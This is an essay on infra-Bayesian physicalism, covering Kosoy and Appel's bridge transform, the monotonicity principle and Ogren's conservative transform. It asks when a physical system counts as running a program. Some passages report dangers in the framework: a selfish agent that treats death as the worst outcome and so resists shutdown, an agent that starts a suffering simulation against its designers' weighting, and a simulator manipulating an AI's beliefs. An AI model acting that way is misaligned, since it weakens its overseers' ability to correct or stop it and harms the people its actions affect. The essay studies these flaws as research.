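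The agent finds itself in the universe by the same method. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It first supposes that its source code, given a red room as input, outputs "lift the left hand", and then supposes that the output is "lift the right hand". If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in each case, then the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

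Losses about the outside world need more programs. Kosoy and Appel work out such a loss for an agent that values patterns in a cellular automaton, such as the number of gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. The programs on the list calculate the state of a cell some steps later from the states of the cells around it. A stretch of the automaton's history counts as real if it includes every earlier cell that could have influenced it and the manifest set settles the outputs of all the programs needed to get from its earlier cells to its later ones. These conditions do what the list of remainders did for the prime tester, so a note giving only the number of gliders after a million steps would not be enough. The diamond maximizer works in roughly the same way, with a theory of physics in place of the automaton, though Kosoy and Appel say they don't yet know how to handle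 a theory that involves chance.

### A check against ordinary agents

Most work on rational agents assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and nothing else passes between them. Kosoy and Appel test the bridge transform on problems of this kind, because strange answers there would count against it.

Suppose an agent enters a room that is red or green with equal probability, and then lifts its left or right hand. Its code maps each color to a hand, so there are four possible policies. LR means "left if red, right if green", and LL, RL and RR are defined likewise. We let the computational universes be these four policies, because the agent's code is the only program of interest. The physical states are the four complete histories: red and left, red and right, green and left, green and right. The agent is totally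 uncertain about its own policy.

If the room is red and the agent lifts its left hand, the manifest set can't contain RL or RR, because an agent with either policy would have lifted its right hand. The largest possible manifest set is therefore {LL, LR}, whose members agree about red and disagree about green. So, as intuition suggests, the code ran on "red", and nothing shows that it ran on "green".

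The bridge transform also gives the right probabilities. LL and RL differ only in what they do in a red room, so they lead to the same history when the room is green, which is half the time. The total variation distance between their distributions over histories is 0.5, so the highest probability that the code doesn't run on "red" is 0.5, which matches the probability that the room is green.

Kosoy and Appel prove this in general for environments in which what the agent sees depends only on what has actually happened so far. The transform counts the agent's code as running on exactly the histories that occur, apart from the smaller manifest sets that the definition always permits. If we translate an ordinary loss over histories into a loss over computations, each policy keeps the expected loss it had in the original problem. The result also holds when the agent has a computer that runs other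 programs, provided that their outputs aren't tied to the agent's decisions.

The proviso excludes agents that simulate themselves. Such an agent should expect to have the simulated experiences too, which an ordinary description of the problem leaves out. A similar mismatch arises when a predictor in the environment simulates a selfish agent to work out what it would do in a situation that never occurs. The agent counts the simulated history among its own, so its loss can depend on something that happened only in the predictor's calculation. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that less selfish agents should be able to avoid, but they haven't shown how.

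Quantum physics is a harder test, and the agreement there is looser. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compares the transform with the Copenhagen interpretation, on which each observation has a single result with a probability given by the Born rule. The article's hypothesis applies the Born rule to each measurable quantity separately and leaves the correlations between quantities unspecified. Under this hypothesis, the highest probability that the agent's code doesn't run on a history differs from the Copenhagen probability that the history doesn't occur, and the code can run on two incompatible histories at once. But the article proves that the two theories nearly agree at the extremes. If the Born rule makes a set of observations very unlikely, the highest probability that the agent is never run on them is close to 1, and if it makes them nearly certain, that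 probability is close to 0.

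## Whether what is running depends on what the agent knows

Chalmers and Kosoy agree that a rock isn't testing a 300-digit number for primality. Chalmers would give that answer no matter who asked, but Kosoy's agents can give it only while they don't know whether the number is prime.

When a reader asked whether one could build a similar theory with ordinary probabilities, Kosoy answered that one couldn't, because with such beliefs the bridge transform makes more or less all programs run all the time. She wrote that if you ask whether the universe is running "2+2", the answer is always yes. An agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can sensibly ask whether the universe is running the program.

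### A rock and a known answer

An agent that is totally uncertain about P, the program that tests the number, could hold that P isn't running, because the rock is in state r whether P outputs 0 or 1.

Suppose instead that the agent knows the number isn't prime, so that P outputs 0. The agent's hypothesis now contains only contributions that put all their weight on (0, r). If P isn't running, the manifest set is {0, 1}, so let u be the probability of the triple (0, {0, 1}, r). One of the functions the definition requires us to try sends both outputs to 1. It turns this triple into (1, {0, 1}, r), which we keep because 1 is in the manifest set. But the hypothesis gives no probability to (1, r), so u must be 0. The only manifest set left is {0}, so P is running even though the universe contains only a rock.

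A fifty-fifty belief leads to nearly the same place. Let a be the probability that the manifest set is {0}, b the probability that it is {1}, and u the probability that it is {0, 1}. If we send both outputs to 0, we strike out the part with manifest set {1} and move everything else onto (0, r), which can have probability at most ½. Sending both outputs to 1 gives the matching limit for (1, r). So

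a + u ≤ ½ and b + u ≤ ½,

and adding these gives a + b + 2u ≤ 1. If the contribution is a full probability distribution, then a + b + u = 1, which leaves no room for u.

The same argument works for any number of programs and any physical world. Write m(α) for the probability of the manifest set α and |α| for the number of its members. If the agent starts with a single probability distribution over outputs and physics, then

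Σ |α| · m(α) ≤ 1.

When the m(α) add up to 1, every manifest set with positive probability must have exactly one member, so every program is running.

Kosoy's "more or less" covers the contributions that add up to less than 1. With a = b = 0 and u = ½, all the conditions hold, but P isn't running. The agent looks for the worst case among all contributions, so this contribution can still affect its choice.

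| Belief about P's output | Highest probability that P is not running, with only a rock |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 1 |
| 50% for each output | 0.5 |
| 90% for 0, 10% for 1 | 0.1 |
| Certainty of 0 | 0 |

The 0.5 in the second row depends on where the loss scale starts. Suppose the loss is 1 if P runs and 2 if it doesn't, instead of 0 and 1. The contribution that leaves P unrun then gives an expected loss of ½ × 2 = 1, the same as if P were certainly running. The agent no longer has a reason to run P, even though we only added 1 to every loss.

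Kosoy adds that an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it will take the stairs, with a loss of 0.1, and assigns a 1% probability to jumping out of the window, with a loss of 1. To evaluate a policy, it counts only the cases in which it follows that policy, without rescaling their probabilities. The loss is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for the stairs and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the window, which is lower, so the agent jumps. With total Knightian uncertainty about its own decision, the losses are 0.1 and 1, and it takes the stairs.

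### Whatever the agent takes for granted

Proposition 2.7 in Kosoy and Appel's paper covers the general case. If the transform gives some probability to a manifest set α together with a physical state x, then the original hypothesis must give some probability to each member of α together with x. The proof in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* picks any member y′ of α and maps every computational universe to y′. The resulting contribution still belongs to the transform and puts positive weight on y′ and x. Dropping α from any contribution in the transform gives a contribution in the original hypothesis, so that hypothesis must give some probability to the pair (y′, x).

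A manifest set therefore can't contain a computational universe that the agent has ruled out. If the agent's hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, all members of every manifest set agree on it, so the fact is manifest whatever the physical world is like. An agent that knew the outputs of all programs would have only one computational universe left, so every program would be running in every rock.

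The triviality problem returns for such an agent. Suppose the hypotheses of the agent beside the switched-off computer include the fact that S outputs 0. Its loss is then 0 whether the computer is on or off. If the electricity to run the computer adds 0.05 to the loss, the agent leaves it off, as it would if Putnam were right.

The revised theory in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still has this problem. One of its examples has two computational universes and a physical world with only one possible state, which therefore can't record anything. If the agent is totally uncertain, the revised transform gives no connection between computations and physics. If the agent knows which computational universe is correct, the manifest set has a single member, so every computation is running.

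If the agent has only partial knowledge, such as that a program's output is an even number, then that fact is manifest but the output itself may not be. The same article points out that a person can know an experience would be unpleasant without anyone having run the full computation. Only knowing exactly how it would be unpleasant requires running it in full.

Learning S's output later also need not stop the agent from running S. Kosoy told Filan that the formalism is updateless, meaning that the agent chooses its whole policy in advance. If it later reads S's output in a newspaper, it still judges its policy by its initial hypotheses, and some of those may leave the output open. Suppose hypotheses with a built-in output for S have a total weight of 0.9, and one that leaves the output open has a weight of 0.1. The first group adds nothing to the loss of either action. The other adds 0.1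 to the loss of leaving the computer off, which is still more than the loss from using electricity. So the agent would leave the computer off only if it were nearly certain of S's output from the start.

### Are manifest facts objective?

Kosoy and Appel ask whether what is running depends on what the agent knows. They wanted a theory that gives no observer a special place, but a hypothesis looks like one agent's subjective knowledge, and the facts in it are automatically manifest.

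Their tentative answer is that knowledge is physical too. If an agent G learns that the 300-digit number isn't prime, the universe now contains a memory of that fact, because G is part of the universe. A second agent that hasn't worked out the answer, but knows that G is a rational physicalist, has to agree that the fact is manifest if G is going to learn it. G's memory is like the paper in the printer example, since it would hold something different if the number had been prime. They conclude that manifesting may be objective in some sense after all.

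This seems right about knowledge an agent has acquired. If G knows S's output because somebody ran S, then S has already run, and G misses nothing by leaving the computer off, since these agents count all copies of a computation as one. If G instead found the output by a shortcut, a loss that also covers S's intermediate results still gives G a reason to switch the computer on.

The answer doesn't cover beliefs that G never learned. Suppose its designers guess that the number isn't prime, build the guess into all of G's hypotheses, and happen to be right. G's memory would have been the same if the number had been prime. A second agent that doesn't share the guess will therefore treat G's memory like the rock and conclude that P isn't running, while G concludes that it is. If both want P to run, only the second will run it. They could disagree even if each knew exactly how the other was built.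 The second agent could settle the disagreement by working out whether the number is prime, but then P would be running because of that work.

Kosoy and Appel list agreement theorems as future work. These would give conditions under which physicalist agents must agree about what is manifest. They want the theorems partly so that an AI and its user can share a loss function, and partly to protect against a kind of attack. A superintelligence in some hypothetical universe might simulate an AI's surroundings so that the AI comes to believe it is inside the simulation, and then does what the simulator wants. Kosoy and Appel would like to show that an AI won't accept a hypothesis that its user couldn't rationally accept.

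This dependence on what the agent knows differs from the dependence on an observer in Searle's argument. Searle's observer can interpret the wall behind him as running WordStar today and a chess program tomorrow. A physicalist agent instead contributes a belief about what a program outputs. That belief is either true or false, and the agent can't make P run by reinterpreting the rock.

The agent doesn't have to be present, either. Suppose the laptop that assembled itself on an empty planet, which on Searle's view computes nothing, starts testing the number. An agent that had never been to the planet and didn't know the answer could correctly say that P was running there, because the contents of the laptop's memory depend on the answer.

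However, the agent can contrast the laptop with a rock only because it doesn't know the answer. To a being that knew all of mathematics, P would be running on the planet even if it held only rocks. One could avoid this by always starting from total uncertainty about every program, together with a rule for how the physical world would turn out under each set of outputs. What is running would then depend only on the rule. But the rule would have to cover cases in which 7 × 9 = 16, and two agents that agreed about everything they could observe might still have different rules.

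### A label hidden in the rock

A follower of Putnam who builds his labels into the physical state is making a new claim about physics, but the agent still needs a reason to reject it. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case, but what follows applies their theorems to it.

Suppose the rock has a hidden label, 0 or 1, in addition to its ordinary state r. Nobody can detect the label, and it affects nothing else. If the label always equals P's output, the two outputs lead to different physical states, (r, 0) and (r, 1), and P is certainly running. The figures below assume total uncertainty about P.

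| Label on the rock | Highest probability that P is not running |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Always 0 | 1 |
| Decided by a fair coin | 1 |
| Completely unknown | 1 |
| Matches P's output 75% of the time | 0.5 |
| Always matches P's output | 0 |

P counts as running only if the hypothesis ties the label to P. The fourth row doesn't meet this condition, because the label there is completely unknown. The label might happen to match P's output every time, but it might not, so a label of 0 is compatible with either output.

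Two of Kosoy and Appel's results concern changes of this kind, in which we replace one set of physical states with a more detailed one. By Proposition 2.10, if we apply the transform to the detailed description and then forget the details, we get beliefs at least as definite as if we had forgotten the details first and then applied the transform. Extra detail can therefore reveal that more programs are running, which is what we want when the detail is real. For example, a description of a desk and the computer on it in terms of atoms includes the contents of the computer's memory, which a description in terms of furniture leaves out.

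By Proposition 2.11, adding detail to a description doesn't change beliefs about what is running if the detail depends on the programs only through the old description, because we can fill it in, perhaps by flipping a coin, without evaluating any more programs. So almost nothing Putnam does changes these beliefs, since he can cut up the rock's history, group the pieces and write a formal state next to each group without knowing anything about P.

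The theorem doesn't apply to the matching label. Someone who knows only that the rock is in state r can't fill in the label without also knowing P's output, so the label depends on P directly. The definition of the transform therefore doesn't exclude the label, but the label would be a peculiar law of nature, which counts against it.

Filan asked Kosoy whether one has to specify carefully which physical situations count as which programs, and she said no. The agent starts with a prior that allows any possibility, including every kind of tie between programs and physics and no tie at all, and evidence narrows it down. But hidden labels keep whatever probability the prior gave them, because the rock looks and behaves the same with or without one.

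The prior she has in mind favours simple hypotheses. It would resemble the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. To allow for Knightian uncertainty, the programs could also consult an oracle, a source of answers about which the agent assumes nothing. A hypothesis with a special label for P has to specify P, a 300-digit number, which takes about 1,000 bits unless P has a shorter description. The label would then reduce the hypothesis's weight by a factor of roughly 10³⁰⁰.

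A simpler hypothesis is that the rock has a hidden label for every program at once. Specifying it only requires describing one computer that can run any program, which might take a few hundred bits. Under this hypothesis, every program runs whatever the agent does, so the hypothesis doesn't affect the comparison between actions.

The labels that could mislead an agent are ones that depend on what it does. Suppose the rock acquires a label matching S's output if and only if the agent hums. On this hypothesis, humming works as well as switching on the computer and uses less electricity. But the hypothesis has to describe humming in terms of particles or fields, which takes a great many bits, so it gets very little weight. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰ can't change an expected loss by more than 10⁻⁶⁰. In conversation with Filan, Kosoy makes a similar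 point about an AI that wonders whether the laws of physics change when someone throws a towel over its camera. This event is simple from the AI's point of view but extremely complicated to describe in terms of physics.

So the agent can ignore Putnam's labels in practice, but it needs both Occam's razor and the bridge transform. This partly resembles Tomasik's proposal, which gives less weight to complicated interpretations of a system, but Kosoy's agent instead penalizes complicated claims about how the world works, as scientists already do. Two agents with different priors might still never agree about a hidden label, since no experiment can provide evidence about it.

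Kosoy has considered dropping the physical states and starting from beliefs about outputs and manifest sets, using only beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged. She thinks this might give much the same theory, but she also says that the agent's prior matters and that physical states may be needed to specify the right one. Whether P is running would depend even more on the prior in this version, because a hypothesis could imply that P is running without mentioning rocks or labels.

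### Records and lookup tables

Kosoy told Filan that her agents don't care how a computation is physically implemented, which is why a newspaper that prints P's output counts as much as the computer that found it.

Suppose someone works out which numbers up to a million are prime and prints the results in a lookup table. Each entry depends on the output of a separate test, so a million tests count as running, including those for numbers that no reader will ever look up. Consulting the table doesn't add to the tests that count as running, and burning it doesn't remove any, because a physical state can be a whole history, which still includes the table. Chalmers had to ask whether a machine that uses a giant table implements the same automaton as a machine that calculates. For Kosoy's agents, whether the table is used hardly matters, because its existence has already settled the outputs.

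The table's origin does matter. If a monkey had typed the same table by hitting keys at random, the entries would have been the same whatever the tests output, so the table wouldn't make any of the tests run. If the agent thinks an entry has a 70% chance of having been calculated and a 30% chance of being a random guess between "prime" and "not prime", the probability that its test isn't running is at most 0.3.

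Tables have odd consequences for a selfish agent, whose loss depends on which histories its own code runs on. For the agent that lifted its left hand in the red room, the largest manifest set was {LL, LR}, which left open what it would do in a green one. Now suppose a note on the wall reliably shows which hand the agent would have lifted in a green room, and the word on it is "right". Only LR fits, so the manifest set is {LR}, and the code counts as having run on "green" as well. By the definition of the selfish loss, the agent has therefore been in both rooms, even though the note is the only trace of the green one.

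If someone printed a table of the agent's choices for every possible history, the agent would count as having lived all the histories that its own choices allow. Its best-off copy determines its loss, so a bath and tasty food that appear only in a line of the table could be enough to satisfy it. Kosoy and Appel noticed this sort of problem with predictors that simulate the agent, but the table would cause it even if whoever made the table had found a shortcut to the choices without simulating the agent.

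As with the prime tester, the designers can fix most of this by adding programs for the intermediate steps. Here, those programs would output what is in the agent's memory as it looks at the green walls, which the word "right" doesn't determine. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses this richer form in its example of someone being kissed in a thunderstorm, where the output is an exact mathematical account of how the person's brain responds. A complete printed log of the steps would still count as the code running, but such a log would normally exist only because someone had run the code, in which case the agent is correct that it ran.

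### What the computational universe stands for

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, raised a more basic doubt in an online discussion with her. He called infra-Bayesian physicalism a plausible guess and saw that it gave consistent answers to philosophical questions. But he couldn't connect Γ, the set of assignments of outputs to programs, with any view he understood of what it means for a physical process to carry out a computation. He thought that taking the theory seriously as philosophy would require him to believe that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

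Soares wanted an argument that started from his own confusions and explained them. One of them was whether he switches to a different algorithm when he drinks alcohol. According to the transform, his sober program isn't running at a given moment if his arm would move the same way whatever that program output. But Soares said he wanted to see where his intuitions had gone wrong, not to get consistent answers to such questions.

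Kosoy replied that she evaluates philosophical claims differently. She asks whether one can build an elegant and coherent mathematical theory around a claim, whether the theory has the properties one would reasonably want, and whether it fits with other trusted theories. If it lacks a desirable property, she asks whether one can prove that no theory could have it. She agreed that explaining people's intuitions provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is noisy because it depends on details of human psychology that vary from person to person.

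Her criteria are reasonable, and few philosophical accounts of implementation come with as many theorems. But Soares's question is more than a matter of taste, because its two obvious answers have different consequences. If Γ represents only what the agent doesn't know about mathematics, we don't have to add anything to the universe, but a program can stop counting as "not running" merely because an agent takes its output for granted. If Γ represents something in the world that could have been otherwise, there can be a fact about what is running that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. But then we have to make sense of the idea that 7 × 9 might have been 16 and that calculators would then have shown 16. Kosoy and Appel's discussion of objectivity fits the first answer better.

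*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes listing the properties that a bridge transform should have and proving that only one transform has them all, which would suit Kosoy's way of judging theories. Nobody has shown whether any transform could also satisfy the condition that an agent who knows the answer and one who doesn't must agree about the rock.

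## Whether everything might be running after all

The bridge transform can make an agent certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. For the rock, Kosoy and Appel's definition allows a probability of 1 that P is not running, but also a probability of 1 that P is running. Their 2021 theory allows certainty that the program is running for every program and every object, so the agent can never rule out Putnam's claim that everything is running everywhere. This is a problem for an agent that wants to prevent a program from running, though an agent that wants programs to run can ignore it.

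### Why the agent can't rule anything out

By Proposition 2.4 in Kosoy and Appel's paper, the bridge transform is *downward closed*. One triple is below another if they have the same computational universe and physical state, but the lower one has a smaller manifest set, so that more computations are running. For the rock, (0, {0}, r) is below (0, {0, 1}, r). Downward closure means that if we move some of the probability in any contribution in the transform to lower triples, the result is also in the transform. We can move all of it to triples whose manifest sets have a single member, in which case every program is running.

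This follows from the definition. With smaller manifest sets, we strike out at least as much after changing the outputs, so what remains is no larger than before. A hypothesis contains every contribution smaller than one of its members.

Kosoy and Appel wanted this property because one can always describe the world in more detail. Suppose a hypothesis describes the rock only by its weight and color, which don't depend on P, and a more detailed hypothesis adds that a tiny chip inside the rock is running P. The chip would prove the agent wrong if it had concluded from the weight and color that P wasn't running, but would only narrow its uncertainty if it had left the question open, which is how Kosoy and Appel think added detail should work. The agent can't safely stop at any level of detail, either. Kosoy told Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out something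 smaller that encodes lots of suffering humans.

### Planning for the worst

An agent that wants S to run and plans for the worst case can ignore the hidden chip. Such a chip might be running S even with the computer off, which would only be good for the agent. In the worst case, no such chip is running S, so the agent still switches the computer on.

Now suppose the agent wants to prevent T, the program that simulates a miserable minute. The agent's loss f is 1 if T runs and 0 if it doesn't. The hidden chip would make the loss 1, and the agent can never rule out that the chip exists.

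Proposition 3.1 lets us calculate the result. For any loss f, define a second loss by looking at every way in which more computations could be running:

f_max(y, α) = the largest f(y, β), over all sets β that contain y and lie within α.

By the proposition, f and f_max have the same worst-case expected loss when the set of contributions is downward closed. The set {y} is always one of the choices for β, and every program, including T, runs under {y}. So f_max is 1 everywhere, and the expected loss is 1 for a rock, a computer running T and a computer that is off.

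Kosoy and Appel don't work through this penalty. It follows from their proposition, applied before the agent restricts its beliefs to the cases in which it obeys a particular policy. That restriction could matter in general, because the manifest set determines which of the agent's histories count as real, but it doesn't help an agent that only decides whether to switch on the computer that runs T. If the agent leaves the computer off, the screen is blank, but the definition still allows a manifest set containing only the true computational universe, in which the agent left the computer off and T is running anyway. The loss is 1 whether the agent switches the computer on or leaves it off.

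Indifference becomes dangerous when the agent also wants something else. Suppose one button starts both S and T, and the loss is 1 if T runs, plus 0.05 if S doesn't. If the agent doesn't press the button, the worst case is that T is running somewhere unseen and S isn't running, for a loss of 1.05. If it does, both run and the loss is 1. So it presses the button, even though its designers rated the harm as 20 times greater than the benefit. The theory therefore meets the requirement that actions affect what runs, but only for computations the agent wants.

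### The monotonicity principle

An agent with the loss f acts as if its loss were f_max, so Kosoy and Appel suggest that designers might as well write a loss that already has this form. This requirement is the *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more computations must never increase the loss. Kosoy described it to Filan as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

She gave a reader an example with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let R be the program that computes the agent's action after it sees red, and G the program that computes its action after it sees green. The principle requires

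L(neither) ≥ L(R only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(G only) ≥ L(both).

Running both programs must be at least as good as running either one alone, which must be at least as good as running neither. The principle doesn't restrict how running R alone compares with running G alone.

Suppose the designers ignore the principle because red rooms are pleasant and green ones are painful. The numbers in the middle column are made up, and the last column follows from Proposition 3.1.

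| Programs running | Loss the designers wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| R only | 0 | 0.6 |
| G only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent still prefers a red room to a green one. But it is indifferent between seeing only the green room and seeing neither room, though the designers thought seeing neither was better. It also doesn't mind if someone adds a green room to its red one.

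The principle therefore allows an agent to prefer one thing to another, but not to prefer nothing to something. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel compute a selfish agent's loss from the history its code has run on, followed by the worst possible continuation. An agent that dies after a pleasant Monday has the same loss as one that goes on to have the worst possible Tuesday. Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. Extra copies of the agent can never increase its loss, however miserable they are. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and creating an additional, separate world can never be bad.

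### How much harm would it do?

Kosoy and Appel argue that the principle might not do much harm in practice. They imagine an AI that learns a loss function from a user who cares about complete histories of the world. A history in which people suffer can have a higher loss than one in which they are happy, so the AI will steer towards the happy one. They see two ways this could go wrong. The AI might have to choose between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse, though they think something must already have gone terribly wrong by then. Or it might create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. They say there is usually no incentive to do this, but an AI serving several people might give each a separate world, and one person's world might contain what another considers atrocities.

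This is reassuring about misery in the main history, but much less so about simulations. The people in T live in a separate small world, so an AI that already has a good history elsewhere incurs no extra loss by adding theirs. The designers could instead treat the computer as part of the main history and assign a high loss to any history in which a computer runs T. But they would then have to specify which patterns in that history count as running T, which they had hoped the bridge transform would do for them.

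Kosoy has also suggested that an agent may not need penalties, because the universe is effectively finite and can run only so many computations. Running T uses up resources that could have run something better, so an agent that merely likes good programs has a reason to avoid bad ones. This would stop an agent from filling data centers with T for no reason, but not from pressing the button that starts S and T together if no other way to run S uses fewer resources.

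One critic has argued that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself, not from the bridge transform. Suppose an agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, and thinks that repeating exactly the same suffering adds little to its badness. It will assume that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of any torture it might carry out, so one more makes almost no difference. It makes no such assumption about pleasures, so it will torture someone if doing so gets a child an ice cream. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this because of how hypotheses behave when one adds detail. She thinks this behavior is probably important for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

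### Four responses

Most people can imagine a life worse than death or a world worse than no world at all, so Kosoy and Appel need an explanation. They offer four possible ones, roughly in order of plausibility.

The one they consider most plausible is that human beings aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and it took us many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. We might then need a separate theory of agents who put themselves at the center of a physical universe, which would also cover which of several copies such an agent should expect to be. Kosoy later sketched an AI that treats its user as special in this way. Its loss can depend on what the user does and observes, and the monotonicity principle doesn't restrict that part. But each hypothesis then needs a rule connecting physics to the user's experiences, which physicalism had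 avoided, and a loss based only on the user's actions and observations leaves out suffering that the user never sees. Kosoy also lets the loss depend on computations, but that part would have to be monotonic.

They also consider that the formalism may be wrong. Keeping only the contributions with the largest manifest sets would be an easy way to avoid the principle, but they expect this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

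Another possibility is that the agent can't be sure what follows death, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it can rank death above the worst possible outcome. Its apparent preference for death over torture would then partly reflect the chance it gives to an afterlife. This seems a strange account of people who are quite sure that death is the end and still want to avoid torture more than death.

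Their final option is to accept the principle and its consequences. That is consistent, but people would have to give up the view that creating a miserable person is bad in itself, which is more convincing than most of the arguments for valuing computations.

### A transform that can deny

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which uses Kosoy's mathematics to remove the principle. It starts with what the agent may believe about running programs, leaving physics aside. A *computationalist hypothesis* is an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (y, α) such that

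supp Θ ⊆ elΓ,

and, for every function s from Γ to Γ,

χ_elΓ (s × id)₍*₎ Θ ⊆ Θ.

As before, the true computational universe must belong to the manifest set. The hypothesis must also allow the result of any change to the outputs that stays within the manifest set. For example, if it allows computational universe 1 to be correct when the manifest set is {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow universes 2 and 3 to be correct with that manifest set. This means the agent can't be sure of an answer that nothing has computed.

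The condition also connects programs with each other. Suppose a machine runs T if the 300-digit number is prime, and T runs nowhere if it isn't. Whether T runs then reveals P's output, so by one of Ogren's propositions P must be running too. This makes sense, because the machine has to determine whether the number is prime before acting on the answer.

Beliefs that come from the 2021 transform satisfy both conditions, but so do beliefs that aren't downward closed, including some that rule out a program's running. To get such beliefs from a hypothesis about physics, Ogren defines the *conservative bridge transform*:

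1. Apply the 2021 transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if we can't add probability to it, or move probability to larger manifest sets, without leaving the transform.
3. Apply every function s to the contributions that are left, and strike out triples as before.
4. Add all weighted averages, limits and smaller contributions.

The smaller contributions in step 4 have lower probabilities but not smaller manifest sets, so the possibilities that step 2 removed don't come back. Kosoy's informal reading is that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

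To find the penalty for T, suppose T ends by outputting one bit, and the agent is totally uncertain which. A rock is in state r whichever bit T outputs. The 2021 transform allows (0, {0}, r), in which T is running, but a contribution that puts probability there isn't maximal, because we can move that probability up to (0, {0, 1}, r). Every maximal contribution puts all its probability on the manifest set {0, 1}. Step 3 may change the output from 0 to 1, but it doesn't change the manifest set. So T is not running, and the loss is 0.

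Now take a computer that works out T and always prints its output. As with the printer that tested for primes, a 0 on the paper forces the manifest set to be {0}. We can't move any probability up, so (0, {0}, "0") remains after step 2, and the loss is 1.

| System | Expected loss, 2021 transform | Expected loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Computer that prints T's output | 1 | 1 |
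| The same, with a 10% chance of a misprint | 1 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the hypothesis describes only the paper. The 2021 transform allowed "not running" with a probability of at most 0.2, and the conservative transform keeps only the contributions that use this allowance as fully as possible.

The agent now correctly leaves the button alone, since neither program then runs and the loss is 0.05, while pressing it gives a loss of 1. Designers of selfish agents can now also make miserable copies count, not just the best-off one.

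### What the conservative transform gives up

In the 2021 theory, ruling out possibilities about outputs and physics never adds possibilities about what is running. The conservative transform lacks this property, as Ogren shows with two computational universes and a single physical state. When the agent narrows its hypothesis from total uncertainty to universe 1, the manifest set changes from {1, 2} to {1}, a possibility the agent had previously excluded.

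This means that an agent that plans for the worst can expect a greater loss after ruling out some possibilities, even though the worst of those remaining shouldn't be worse than before. Suppose universes 1 and 2 stand for the two outputs of T, and the only physical object is a rock. An agent that doesn't know T's output has an expected loss of 0. An agent whose hypothesis includes the correct output has an expected loss of 1, although the rock is the same and nobody has suffered. The agent that takes an answer for granted had the same problem earlier, but there it was left with no reason to run S, whereas here it thinks that T is already running.

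Adding physical detail causes a similar problem. Given only the rock's weight and color, an agent using the conservative transform concludes that T isn't running there. Given a more detailed description that includes the chip, the agent concludes that T is running. The 2021 theory avoided this conflict because it never ruled out any computation.

A more worrying problem is that the conservative transform treats not knowing whether two things are connected as knowing that they aren't. Suppose the rock has a label, and the agent has no idea whether the label depends on T's output. The 2021 transform leaves open whether T is running. The conservative transform rules it out, because the agent's hypothesis contains no reason why T must be running. People often reason this way about quarks, which seems reasonable, but it seems much less reasonable for a sealed data center that the agent knows nothing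 about.

An agent with many hypotheses is partly protected from this. Suppose it gives 99% of its weight to hypotheses on which T runs inside every quark whatever the agent does, and 1% to a hypothesis on which T runs only if the agent presses a button. Its expected penalty is 1 if it presses the button and 0.99 if it doesn't, so it still has a reason not to press it. In the 2021 theory, hidden copies of T were possible within every hypothesis, so the worst case was the same for both actions. Here the hidden copies belong to separate, weighted hypotheses, which add the same penalty to both actions and so don't affect the choice. The designers still need a prior that gives reasonable weight to a connection between the data center and T, because the transform doesn't provide one.

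*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that some of the old theory's good properties still hold. Mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are still computationalist hypotheses, and applying the conservative transform to beliefs about what is running leaves those beliefs unchanged. But several proofs in the work on quantum mechanics use the monotonicity principle, so someone would have to redo them. Ogren also doesn't prove that the conservative transform is the only reasonable one.

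### Learning that something isn't running

Ogren considers the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining hole. Such a theory would give upper limits on an agent's *regret*, the extra loss it suffers because it didn't know the truth from the start. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel hadn't proved any such limits in 2021, but she thought some simple ones should hold. For example, if an agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that causes almost no loss, it should do about as well as if it had always known.

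Research on ordinary infra-Bayesian agents doesn't fill this gap. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes how such an agent learns from an observation. Like a Bayesian agent, it restricts its beliefs to the possibilities that fit the observation, but it also adds the value it expected from the other possibilities to its score as a constant. This keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans. Those scores depend on sequences of actions and observations, but an agent that cares about T also has to learn whether T is running in places it can't observe.

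An agent can learn that a program is running, for instance by reading its output on a printer, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't running, because no observation rules out a hidden chip. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle was right about this, and that it still limits what one can prove about learning in the new theory. The conservative transform lets an agent believe that T isn't running, but that belief has to come largely from the agent's prior.

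An agent that fears T may also have to run T to find out about it, though it can often use shortcuts instead. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that an agent too afraid of simulating suffering might fail to learn. It suggests letting the agent ignore such simulations as long as they happen on a single trusted computer, although the people in T would suffer just as much there as on any other computer.
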